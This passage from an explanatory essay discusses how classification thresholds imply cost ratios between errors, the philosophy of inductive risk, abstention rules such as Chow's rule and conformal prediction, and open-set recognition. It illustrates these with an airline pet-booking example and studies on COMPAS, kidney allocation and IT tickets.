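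scikit-learn also offers a "balanced" setting, which gives rarer categories larger weights. If one dog in ten is snub-nosed, each snub-nosed example gets nine times the weight of any other. If one in fifty is, it gets 49 times the weight. The name sounds neutral, but the setting makes the cost ratio depend on how common snub-nosed dogs are, although the danger to each dog in the hold is the same.

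A programmer can change the threshold from 0.5 with scikit-learn's tuning tool, which by default maximises balanced accuracy, the average across categories of the share that the classifier labels correctly. If the probabilities are accurate, the best threshold by that measure equals the share of snub-nosed dogs in the data, which again implies the ratios of 9 and 49. The scikit-learn guide advises users to choose a measure that is meaningful for their own case.

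Many organisations have never compared the costs of the two kinds of error. Russell finds that most justice systems take no explicit position on whether it is worse to intervene needlessly or to miss someone who will reoffend. Studies of their risk assessment tools usually report overall accuracy. Russell cites two, from Minnesota and New York, that evaluated tools for young offenders without examining false positive or false negative rates. A needless intervention can mean detention, lost schooling and a higher chance of later arrest. These harms fall on separate people and attract little notice, while a single missed case can upset a community, so officials sometimes have an incentive to intervene too much.

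### What a threshold does not reveal

Working backwards from a threshold to a ratio of error costs gives a meaningful result only if the scores are calibrated. For example, about 10% of the dogs with a score of 0.1 should be snub-nosed. Many classifiers produce scores that aren't calibrated. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each feature of an input as independent of the others. They tend to rank cases correctly but give scores too close to 0 or 1.

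Bakalar and colleagues therefore distinguish the software's setting from what they call the implied threshold, which is the share of cases at the cut-off that turn out to be positive. Suppose the form blocks at a score of 0.5, but only 10% of the dogs with that score are snub-nosed. The implied threshold is then 0.1, and the form behaves as though the cost ratio were 9, although a setting of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 1. An auditor would need to know the outcomes of cases near the cut-off as well as the setting.

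Poor calibration can also produce different thresholds for different people. Long imagines a risk score on which 8 out of 10 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but a 60% chance for Black defendants. A judge who detains everyone with a score of 8 or more is in effect detaining Black defendants on weaker evidence.

A developer sometimes has a good reason to depart from the threshold that the costs imply. In one of Dominitz and Manski's calculations, the costs implied a threshold of 0.8, but with a model that incorrectly used a straight-line relationship, a threshold of 0.9 gave the lowest maximum regret. An outsider who inferred the developer's view of the costs from the 0.9 would be wrong, because the increase from 0.8 corrects for the faulty model.

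Staffing can set a threshold too. Suppose owners can phone an agent when the form blocks their booking, and the agents can take 50 calls a day. The airline might choose a threshold that blocks about 50 bookings a day. When fewer agents are available, the airline raises the threshold, which lowers the implied cost of endangering a dog even though nobody has reassessed that harm. Bakalar and colleagues write that decisions in many real systems come from rules of thumb, inertia and possibly mistakes. So the ratio of 59 in the breast cancer guideline follows from arithmetic, but it is not evidence that any doctor compared 59 women taking an unnecessary drug with one untreated cancer.

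### Cost ratios and error counts

A cost ratio of 4 does not mean that a system will make four false positives for every false negative. In their chemotherapy example, Bakalar and colleagues suppose that missing a cancer is four times as bad as giving needless chemotherapy, so the doctor treats anyone whose risk is above 20%. Their imaginary patients fall into four risk categories, from 10% to 50%. Applying the same rule to women and men gives these results:

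| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 34 | 32 |
| Patients with cancer | 9 (26%) | 7 (22%) |
| False positives | 11 | 6 |
| False negatives | 2 | 3 |
| False positives per false negative | 5.5 | 2 |
| Share of cancers missed | 22% | 43% |

The doctor values men's and women's lives equally here, but misses a much larger share of the men's cancers because more of the men with cancer are in the low-risk categories. Equalising the shares would require treating more low-risk men or fewer high-risk women. Judged by the doctor's own cost ratio, either change would make at least one group worse off without helping the other.

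With any cut-off between 1/6 and 1/4, the doctor would have selected the same women for treatment, so an observer could infer from those choices only that the ratio lay between 3 and 5.

A well-known dispute about COMPAS, a risk score that US judges use in bail decisions, depended on the same distinction. The news organisation ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida, and counted scores of 5 to 10 as high risk, a division that COMPAS does not make. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had scores in that range. Yet a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Long explains that a calibrated score with one cut-off will produce a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. The rearrest rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

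Long concludes that the gap in false positive rates is not in itself evidence of unfairness. COMPAS could still be unfair, because arrest records can be heavily biased, and a score that predicts rearrest accurately may be a poor guide to who commits crimes.

### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk".

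*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) illustrates the argument with a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of ball bearings for roller skates. If tests give both batches the same probability of being sound, a factory might reasonably accept the bearings and reject the vaccine, because a bad vaccine does far more harm.

Jeffrey agreed with this but drew the opposite conclusion about scientists. The hypothesis that a vaccine contains no live virus does not specify who will receive the vaccine. A vet treating pet monkeys could accept a lower probability that it is safe than a doctor treating children could. Any single verdict would be wrong for one of them, and applying the doctor's stricter standard to both would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey therefore proposed that scientists report the probability and leave the decision to the people who know what is at stake.

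Rudner had already objected to this proposal on the grounds that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept such hypotheses either. But he considered this one of the most serious objections to his view, and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

Douglas (2000) makes the objection practical in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* by arguing that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In one of her cases, a 1978 study, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the results. By 1990, pathologists had examined the same rat liver slides three times and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The paper industry requested the last review, in which a panel of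 seven settled disagreements by majority vote.

Counting doubtful growths as harmless makes dioxin look safer and tends to weaken regulation, while counting them as cancers does the reverse. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have removed the problem, because visible liver damage would still have shown which rats were on higher doses. An official who received only the final tumour rate could not weigh the errors behind it.

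People who label training data face the same choice. Someone labelling the airline's photographs has to decide whether a dog with a fairly short muzzle counts as snub-nosed. If the labeller counts all such dogs as snub-nosed, the classifier will assign higher probabilities to similar dogs. The airline could raise its threshold to compensate, but only if it knew how the labeller had classified them.

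Douglas thinks values should help decide which mistakes to risk when the evidence leaves room for doubt, but they cannot replace evidence. Wanting a hypothesis to be true is no reason to believe it, and values have no role when the chance of error is negligible or an error would affect nothing outside the research.

Inductive risk also affects the decision to use a classifier at all. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest in which machine learning models predicted people's life outcomes with little success. People who wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict may give up on useful public programmes, while those who wrongly conclude that they are easy to predict may waste money on bad ones. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes a view that the philosophical debate has largely ended in favour of a role for values. The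 paper leaves open whether the debate is over, but argues that society cannot avoid value judgements when it is uncertain about the effects of its policies.

### Systems that report and systems that act

Jeffrey's division of labour suits a system that reports to a person. If the booking form shows a clerk that a dog has a 15% chance of being snub-nosed, the clerk can take account of the weather and the length of the flight. A pet insurer could use the same number with different error costs. Douglas's objection still applies to how the classifier produced the number. And if the form shows the clerk a red flag above 10% instead of the number, a designer has already chosen the threshold.

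The proposal does not work when a system acts by itself. When no clerk is on duty, the form has to block the booking or let it through, and a probability of 15% does not determine which. Uber's test car also had to brake or keep going. Someone has to choose the threshold in advance, and that choice implies a ratio between the costs of the two possible errors.

Jeffrey's argument still shows what is wrong with a threshold meant for everyone. The developers of a general-purpose library are like a scientist who approves a vaccine without knowing whether it is for children or monkeys. Their default of 0.5 may be a sensible placeholder, but it cannot reflect a judgement about any particular use. Jeffrey's alternative to reporting a probability was to make a separate decision for each use. A library can require this by not running until the programmer supplies a threshold.

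Long calls thresholds value-laden because they reflect how the people who set them weigh one error against the other, and holds that a fair procedure gives appropriate weight to the interests of everyone exposed to the risk of error. On this view, if wrongful detention does more harm to the members of one group, a higher threshold for detaining them may be justified or even required, but a difference in base rates alone is not a reason to raise it.

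Long treats the expected-value formula as only one position on how to choose under uncertainty. Detaining someone who would not have offended may violate their rights as well as harm them, and many people deny that preventing enough crimes can make up for that. It is also unclear how much the interests of families, neighbours and possible victims should count. A court that rejects the formula but uses a risk score still needs a threshold, because it has to detain some people and release others. If it detains everyone with at least a 10% chance of rearrest, nine out of ten people detained at the cut-off would not have been rearrested.

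## How a classifier decides to give no answer

A court has to detain a defendant or release them, but many automated systems can also give no answer. In 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain. Besides the numbers in the two-action formula, his rule needs *d*, the penalty for abstaining.

### Chow's rule

In the simplest version, a correct answer costs nothing, any wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs *d*. If the likeliest category has probability *q*, answering costs 1 − *q* on average, while abstaining costs *d* whatever the input is. The classifier should therefore abstain when

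*q* < 1 − *d*.

The booking form's threshold of 0.70 corresponds to a *d* of 0.30, which makes ten unanswered photographs as bad as three wrong breeds. For the pug and Labrador cross, with a top score of 0.48, guessing would give an average loss of 0.52, so the form should abstain. For the Labrador, with a score of 0.92, answering gives an average loss of only 0.08.

Schuster notes an upper limit on *d*. The highest of four probabilities is at least 0.25, so guessing the most likely of four breeds carries an average penalty of at most 0.75. If the penalty for abstaining is higher than that, the form should always guess. With two categories, the limit is 0.5.

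The rule changes when one error is worse than the other. Let *p* again be the chance that the dog is snub-nosed:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Let the booking through | *p* × C_FN |
| Block it | (1 − *p*) × C_FP |
| Abstain | *d* |

Abstaining is cheaper than letting the booking through when *p* is above *d*/C_FN, and cheaper than blocking it when *p* is below 1 − *d*/C_FP. The form should therefore abstain when

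*d*/C_FN < *p* < 1 − *d*/C_FP.

With the airline's costs of 1 for a false positive and 9 for a false negative, and a *d* of 0.5, the form abstains between 0.056 and 0.5. Without the option to abstain, it would have let through a dog with an 8% chance of being snub-nosed and blocked one with a 30% chance. Now it leaves both undecided. As abstaining gets dearer, the range shrinks:

| *d* | Let through | Abstain | Block |
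|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 0.011 | 0.011 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
| 0.5 | Below 0.056 | 0.056 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| 0.8 | Below 0.089 | 0.089 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |
| 0.9 or more | Below 0.1 | Never | Above 0.1 |

The range of probabilities where abstaining is best disappears once *d*, the loss from abstaining, reaches C_FP × C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN), which is 0.9 here. At the two-action threshold of 0.1, blocking and letting through each have an expected loss of 0.9. At every other probability, the better of the two has a lower expected loss, so abstaining is never the best choice when *d* is above 0.9.

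### What the abstention cost pays for

When a classifier returns ∅, meaning no answer, any harm comes from what happens next, which might be a request for a second photograph, ten minutes of extra work for a clerk or a missed flight. The penalty *d* represents that harm, so nobody can set it before choosing the fallback action.

Suppose a developer sets *d* at 0.5 because a clerk will look at each unanswered photograph. The airline later keeps the same classifier and thresholds but stops staffing the desk at night and lets the unanswered bookings through. Letting through a dog with a 40% chance of being snub-nosed costs 3.6 on average, compared with 0.5 for the clerk's check. If the airline blocks the bookings instead, it refuses dogs with only a 6% chance of being snub-nosed, at an average cost of 0.94, when letting them through would have cost 0.54.

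A clerk can also make mistakes, so *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) adds the expected cost of the reviewer's errors to the price of the review. If the clerk's time costs 0.3 and the clerk gets 5% of dogs wrong, *d* is about 0.39 for a dog with a 10% chance of being snub-nosed and 0.55 for one with a 50% chance, because a mistake about the second dog is more likely to be the expensive kind. Singh and colleagues also calculate a break-even price for reviews. If handing over 100 photographs avoids errors that would have cost 38 in total, the reviews save money as long as each costs less than 0.38.

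*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested the rule on 47,837 IT help requests from employees. Software had to route each request to one of eight queues or leave it to a person. Gupta assumed a penalty of 0 for a correct route, 1 for using a person's time and 5 for a wrong route. The software should then route a request only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right, because a 20% chance of a penalty of 5 is as bad as a certain penalty of 1.

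By leaving about a third of the tickets to a person, a simple word-counting classifier cut the average cost from 0.763 to 0.472 and wrong routes from 15.3% to 3.5%. The best cut-off on separate calibration data was a score of 0.60 rather than 0.80, which suggests that the scores understated how often the classifier was right.

Gupta also tried four fairly small language models, each with and without worked examples. After Gupta adjusted the models' stated confidence to correct for overconfidence, seven of the eight set-ups left every ticket to a person, and the other routed 19 out of 1,000. GPT-4o-mini with examples had reported full confidence on every ticket and was right about 46% of them, so no threshold could have separated its good answers from its bad ones. The models saw at most 24 examples and no definitions of the queues, while the word-counting classifier had learned from 33,486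 labelled tickets, so the result is weak evidence of how language models would perform with better instructions.

Even this result depends on the cost assigned to a person's time. Gupta's correction gave every GPT-4o-mini answer the same 48% chance of being right. If a person's time had cost 3 instead of 1, an answer would have needed only a 40% chance of being right, and the same model would have routed every ticket.

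### Three ways to set the cut-off

Many organisations never state an abstention cost. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that this cost can be hard to state when errors and abstentions are measured in different units, such as patients' health and doctors' hours. A common alternative is to fix the coverage, which is the share of inputs that the system answers, and make as few errors as possible. Another is to limit the selective risk, which is the error rate among those inputs, and answer as many inputs as possible.

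Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule, in which the system answers when the expected loss from answering is below a cut-off and abstains when it is above. For inputs exactly at the cut-off, the system may need to choose at random. The formulations lead to different behaviour when the inputs change.

Suppose the airline receives 1,000 photographs a day and counts every wrong breed as equally bad. On an ordinary day, the form has a 2% chance of error on 700 of them, 10% on 200, 30% on 60 and 50% on 40. An abstention cost of 0.2, a coverage of 90% and an error limit of 3.8% all have the same effect: the clerk gets the hardest 100 photographs, and the form makes about 34 errors on the other 900. Just before Christmas, owners upload darker, hastier pictures, and the four groups become 500, 200, 150 and 150. If the airline recalculates its cut-off,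 the results are now very different:

| What the airline fixed | Photographs for the clerk | Errors by the form | Error rate on answered photographs | Implied *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention cost of 0.2 | 300 | 30 | 4.3% | 0.2 |
| Coverage of 90% | 100 | 100 | 11.1% | 0.5 |
| Error limit of 3.8% | 355 | 25 | 3.8% | 0.1 |

A stated cost of abstaining shows how the airline weighs a wrong answer against no answer, but it doesn't show that the clerk's queue will triple. Fixed coverage makes the staffing decision visible and protects the clerk from a longer queue. However, it hides the fact that customers and dogs bear the errors on the harder photographs, as they would if the airline had suddenly set the cost of abstaining two and a half times as high. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends a fixed abstention rate when nobody can put a precise cost on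 abstaining and the bottleneck is how fast people can process the cases.

An error limit is probably the easiest of the three to defend in public. But it doesn't show how many people get no answer, and it applies only to the average. With a limit of 3.8% at Christmas, the form still answers 145 photographs on which it has a 10% chance of being wrong, because 500 easy ones bring the average error down. An operator could meet the same limit by adding more easy cases, without improving the answers to hard ones.

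The table assumes that the airline recalculates its cut-off, but developers often choose a cut-off only once, from past data. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for fixed coverage, which is to find the confidence score that the desired share of a held-out sample exceeds. If the airline kept its ordinary cut-off over Christmas, the clerk would get 300 photographs under all three policies, and two of the three promises would be false.

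None of the formulations settles how to weigh false positives against false negatives. *MOBA* (2019), a proposal for two-category problems, notes that models with a fixed abstention rate still need a figure for how bad each error is, or at least the ratio between the two. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) sets a separate error limit for each category and accepts the abstention needed to meet both. Under this approach, the airline could promise to misjudge at most 1% of snub-nosed dogs and 5% of the others. It would have to publish two numbers instead of one, which would show which error it tolerates more.

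### Conformal guarantees

An error limit based on estimated probabilities is unreliable if those estimates are inaccurate. Conformal prediction avoids relying on them by returning a set of labels instead of one. It tries each possible label on the new input and keeps those that do not make the input look too unusual compared with earlier labelled examples. If the user accepts an error rate of 5%, the set will contain the correct label at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the new input and the earlier examples are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

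*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a rule for abstaining when there are two labels. The system answers only if the set contains exactly one label. A set with both labels leads to ambiguity rejection, and an empty set leads to novelty rejection.

The 95% applies to all inputs together, so the error rate among inputs that get a single label can be higher than 5%. Suppose that out of 100 inputs, 60 get one label and 40 get both. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so all five expected errors fall among the 60 single-label answers, an error rate of 8.3%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that several earlier papers had used incorrect formulas for this rate.

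The guarantee is also an average over categories. Singh and colleagues describe a system that meets a 90% target overall while including the right label for 96% of common cases and fewer than 1% of rare ones, such as fraud. Calculating a separate cut-off for each category fixes this. Across 15 datasets, it raised the share of rare cases whose set contained the right label by an average of 61.7 percentage points. However, many of the larger sets contain both labels, so someone has to review those cases.

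### Kidneys that are hard to place

Chow's rule assumes the probability is known. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues built a system that abstains when the probability is too uncertain to determine the decision (*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, 2026).

In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys that US surgeons recovered from dead donors were never transplanted. Coordinators normally offer a kidney to patients in a ranked order, but it deteriorates while they make the offers. They can place it faster by leaving the order, but this means passing over some patients. A classifier estimates the chance, *p*, that someone among the first 100 candidates will accept the kidney. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order carries a penalty of 1, because the kidney may go to waste. Offering an easy-to-place kidney out of order carries a penalty of β. The coordinators should therefore keep to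 the order when *p* is at least 1/(1 + β).

Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5, which gives a threshold of 2/3 and treats a wasted kidney as twice as bad as an unnecessary departure from the order. They used a decision tree and a list of 80 rules to sort kidneys into groups, and calculated a 99% confidence interval for each group's acceptance rate. A model recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of 2/3. For one group of apparently good kidneys with some scarring, the interval ran from 0.486 to 0.710, so the tree made no recommendation.

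This differs from Chow's rule because a group with an acceptance rate of 0.70 and a narrow interval gets a recommendation, even though the two actions have almost the same expected loss. With enough data, the system would hardly ever abstain. The study doesn't assign a value to a reviewer's time, but its use of a 99% interval instead of a 95% one has a similar effect to lowering *d*, because wider intervals send more cases to review.

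In a test on 21,574 kidneys, the two models agreed on an action for 79.4%. For another 14.2%, one model recommended an action and the other abstained, and the system followed the recommendation. The system resolved 93.5% in total and deferred the other 6.5%, or 1,393 kidneys. Both models abstained on 1,043 of these and recommended opposite actions for the other 350.

In the test, a more complex model (XGBoost) rather than a doctor chose an action for each deferred kidney. Accuracy was 70.4% on these kidneys, compared with 85.3% on those where the two simpler models agreed. The test therefore does not show how much human review would cost or how accurate it would be.

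The system did not defer the hardest cases. XGBoost was right about 65% of the time on kidneys for which only one model gave an answer, which was worse than on the kidneys the system deferred. The system's own recommendations for these single-answer kidneys were right only 57% to 61% of the time. A stricter version that deferred them as well would have deferred 20.6% of all kidneys and lowered the average cost from 0.143 to 0.135. Using XGBoost for every kidney would have lowered it further, to 0.131. The advantage of the system's simpler models was that people can read and check their rules.

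The data record what doctors accepted in the past, so a model can be confident about a mistaken habit. Pollack and colleagues asked an AI agent based on GPT-6 to compare 113 of the system's rules with the clinical literature. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of the eight concerned high creatinine, a sign of kidney injury, in donors whose kidneys may recover. If the hospital system accepted all this advice, the share of kidneys needing review would rise from 6.5% to about 19%.

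The researchers call the audit exploratory. They had told the agent to prioritise rules about creatinine, which may partly explain why it flagged so many. The agent also chose its own papers and criteria, and no clinician had validated its conclusions. But confidence intervals could not have revealed the possible problems the audit found, because more data about past refusals would only have increased the models' confidence.

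### Abstention and suspended judgement

In the kidney system, the models make their estimates first, and a separate rule then determines whether the system acts on them. Schuster calls this arrangement "attached" and asks whether it resembles what philosophers call suspending judgement, a neutral attitude that is neither belief nor disbelief.

Schuster concludes that an attached system does not suspend judgement. By the time its second part intervenes, the system has already chosen an answer to the question "Which breed is this?" The second part addresses a different question, whether that answer is certain enough. A "merged" system comes closer to suspending judgement because it learns to abstain as one of its possible responses to the original question.

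Developers can train a merged system to abstain in two ways. They can label some of the training photographs "abstain", but Schuster argues that this makes abstention one more regular answer, like a fifth breed. Or they can leave the labels alone and assign a small loss whenever the system abstains during training, say 0.2, compared with 1 for an error. The system then learns to abstain when answering has a higher expected loss. Schuster likens this to a person who thinks a question has an answer but lacks the evidence to give it.

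Schuster prefers merged systems partly because they can give better explanations. In one experiment Schuster cites, researchers scrambled the labels of 10% of the training images and put a smudge on each. The system learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map of the areas that influenced its output highlighted the smudge. An attached system can report only that its certainty was too low, or how the evidence divided between the known answers.

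Building abstention into training makes it harder to adjust later. The training loss of 0.2 is the abstention cost *d*, so an airline that loses its night clerk would have to train the system again to change *d*, whereas it could adjust an attached threshold in a minute. With perfect training, both designs would follow Chow's rule and abstain on the same photographs.

Schuster compares a classifier's reasons for giving no answer with people's reasons for suspending judgement. People sometimes lack enough evidence for any answer, which Schuster matches to ambiguity rejection. At other times they have a positive reason to stay neutral, such as knowing that a lottery is fair, and Schuster matches this to novelty rejection. An input's strangeness is itself a reason to abstain, whatever the scores for the known answers, whereas Chow's rule uses only those scores.

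### Why the rule fails on novel inputs

Suppose the photograph of the chair from the booking form has a 99% chance of showing none of the four breeds, a 0.81% chance of showing a dachshund and a 0.19% chance of showing one of the other three. Because the four scores must sum to 1, the classifier rescales the remaining 1% to 100% and gives dachshund a score of 0.81. With a *d* of 0.30, Chow's rule accepts this wrong answer.

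A stricter threshold may not help. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, give the example of an input that fits all the known categories equally well. With four breeds, each gets 0.25 whether the chance that the dog belongs to an unlisted breed is 1% or 99%, so the airline can't use the scores to judge whether the breed is unlisted. They also show a case in which the best rule is to abstain when the top score is above a cut-off that varies with the input. This is the reverse of Chow's rule, and it happens because rescaling inflates the scores most when the missing category is most likely.

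They derive a rule that covers both reasons for abstaining. Let *r* be how many times more common an input is among unfamiliar inputs than among familiar ones. The classifier should abstain when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − *q*) + c_out × *r* > c_in.

Here c_in is the cost of abstaining on a familiar input, c_out is the cost of answering an unfamiliar one, and *q* is the top probability, as before. If c_out is zero, the formula reduces to Chow's rule. If both costs are 0.2, the chair's score of 0.81 contributes only 0.11 to the left-hand side, too little to make the form abstain. But if pictures like it are ten times as common among stray uploads as among photographs of the four breeds, the second term adds 2, and the form abstains. For an ordinary Labrador, *r* is close to zero, so the decision depends almost entirely on the score.

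Conformal rejection has the same problem. A chair among dogs violates the exchangeability assumption, so the guarantee does not cover it. An empty prediction set may not detect the chair either. Singh and colleagues measure strangeness as 1 minus the predicted probability and treat an empty set as a sign of an unusual input. But with two labels and a single cut-off, that measure produces an empty set only when both probabilities are near 0.5, which means the input is ambiguous, and the chair's probability of 0.81 would look quite normal.

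The new formula adds another value choice, c_out, and a quantity, *r*, that is hard to estimate. To calculate *r*, the airline would have to know how often each kind of unfamiliar picture turns up, but it has no training data on most of them. Any practical test for novelty therefore relies on an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

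## How open-set recognition labels an input unknown

Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from classes absent in training, which researchers call unknowns. On the airline's form, the chair is an unknown, and so is a boxer, a snub-nosed breed not among the four listed. The chair looks nothing like the listed breeds, but a boxer photographed from the side could pass for a Labrador. A test that detects one of these unknowns may well miss the other.

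### Why a classifier can be confident about a chair

A neural network first computes a raw score for each category, then turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. Softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each of these powers by their sum. If the chair gets scores of 3 for dachshund, 1 for Labrador and 0 for both pug and bulldog, the powers are 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 1. They add up to 24.8, so the probability for dachshund is 20.1/24.8, or 0.81.

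Raw scores of −7, −9, −10 and −10 would also give 0.81, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. The network could therefore produce the same probabilities after detecting hardly any sign of a dog.

A network can even become more confident as an input gets stranger. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed that a very common type of network is almost always confident about inputs far from its training data. Once an input is far enough away, the network's raw scores change linearly with distance, so the gaps between them usually keep growing. If the chair's scores doubled to 6, 2, 0 and 0, the probability assigned to "dachshund" would rise to 0.98. Hein and colleagues also found a training method that lowers confidence on strange images without making the network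 worse at its original task.

Training adds another problem, because it rewards a network only for learning features that help separate its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog. Similarly, a network that learned to recognise dachshunds by their low, long bodies could mistake a low, long chair for one.

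### Open-space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave the first formal definition of the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They treat each image as a point in a space of measurements, which a classifier divides into regions. A support vector machine, a standard method at the time, might separate dogs from frogs and birds with a flat boundary. It then labels everything on one side "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data, so it would also label a raccoon on that side "dog".

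Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from the training examples open space, and define a classifier's open-space risk as

*R*_O = (size of the open space labelled "dog") / (size of all the space labelled "dog").

If the "dog" region has a size of 100 and 20 of that is near real dogs, the risk is 0.8. The paper's classifier adds a second boundary parallel to the first, which makes the "dog" region a slab. If the slab has a size of 40 and still contains the 20 near real dogs, the risk falls to 0.5.

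A classifier could reduce this risk, *R*_O, to zero by never labelling anything "dog". Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise *R*_O + *λ* × *R*_E, where *R*_E is the error on the training data. A larger *λ* widens the region labelled "dog", so the classifier accepts more real dogs but also more raccoons. The definition leaves the choice of *λ* to the developer.

The formula measures the size of a region, which is a poor guide to how many unknowns will fall there. A small part of open space could receive every boxer in the country. Scheirer and colleagues mention that a better formula could include the frequency of each class, but it would need more assumptions because nobody knows the frequencies of unknown classes.

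### Tests for unfamiliar inputs

The simplest test, used on the booking form, labels an input unknown when its highest class probability falls below a threshold. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, warns that "uncertain is not unknown". Li and colleagues measured the difference on 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known photographs, tests based on the class scores also accepted more than 60% of unknown ones on average. The tests were also too likely to reject some known photographs, such as those showing objects from several categories.

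Another approach measures how far the input is from the known classes. The developer runs the training photographs through the network and records each one's features, the numbers the network computes just before its raw scores. Each breed's features have an average and a typical spread. For a new photograph, the test finds the nearest average and measures the distance to it in units of that spread, which is called the Mahalanobis distance.

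The distance test works only if the network's features separate unknown inputs from the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. They measured the test by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unknown input as stranger than a random known one. It scored 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, because the network's training had not required it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

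In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) combined distance with class scores in a method called OpenMax:

1. For each known class, average the raw scores of the training images that the network classified correctly. The average for hammerhead sharks includes fairly high scores for other sharks and low ones for baseballs.
2. Measure how far those images are from the average, and fit a curve to the 20 largest distances. The curve gives the chance that an image at a given distance is an outlier.
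3. For a new image, find this chance for each of the ten classes with the highest raw scores.
4. Reduce the raw score of each of these classes according to its chance, and give the amount removed to an extra class called "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the classes. Reject the image if "unknown" comes top, or if the top probability is below a threshold.

If step 4 cut the chair's dachshund score to a tenth and halved its Labrador score, "unknown" would receive a score of 2.7 + 0.5 = 3.2. Softmax would then give "unknown" a probability of 0.83.

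Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from known classes, 15,000 from unknown classes, and 15,000 artificial patterns designed to fool a network. OpenMax labelled 3,450 more images correctly than a threshold on the highest probability did, and 9,847 more than the network with no reject option. It did especially well on the artificial patterns. It usually failed on unknown classes that were slight variants of known ones, so it would be more useful for inputs that look unlike any known class.

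OpenMax is now mostly a baseline for newer methods. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) write in *Known Meets Unknown* that methods like it often do poorly when each input has very many features. Many current systems begin with an encoder, a large network already trained to turn images into features, and then apply a simple score. In face, voice and whale identification, the score is usually the input's similarity to the nearest known individual. Other systems use the raw scores directly. The method in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, subtracts the average of the other raw scores from the highest one, which for the chair gives 3 − 0.33 = 2.67. ViM adds a measure of how much of the input lies outside the directions in which the training features vary.

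None of these scores is best in every case. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found that feature-based methods made up 49% of the top group when the unknowns were similar to the known classes and 81% when they were very different. Li and colleagues report that the highest class probability, the oldest of these scores for neural networks, is still competitive.

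Developers can also train on examples of unknowns, for instance by adding a class called "anything else". Li and colleagues did this with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network then labelled bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups, but it had trouble with hamsters and mice. In another experiment, they trained a network to give low-confidence predictions for a large set of images from outside its known classes. It got better at detecting most kinds of unknown, but its accuracy on altered pictures of known classes fell by more than ten percentage points. An airline that trained its system this way might detect more chairs as unknown but fail to recognise some Labradors photographed in snow.

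### Three errors, and who weights them

A system with an "unknown" label can make three kinds of error, and Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) define them in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*:

| Error | On the booking form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | A boxer gets the label "Labrador" | A snub-nosed dog in the hold |
| False rejection | A Labrador gets the label "unknown" | A delay for the owner and a case for the clerk |
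| Misidentification | A pug gets the label "Labrador" | A snub-nosed dog in the hold |

Researchers often report only two rates. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) gives the standard pair: the share of unknown inputs the system accepts, and the share of known inputs it rejects or misidentifies. The second rate doesn't distinguish between rejecting a known input, which leaves a Labrador waiting for the clerk, and misidentifying one, which puts a pug in the hold.

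Even three rates are too few for the airline, because they count errors that do no harm. If the form labels a boxer "bulldog", that is a false acceptance, but the form correctly blocks the booking. A dachshund mislabelled as a Labrador still flies safely.

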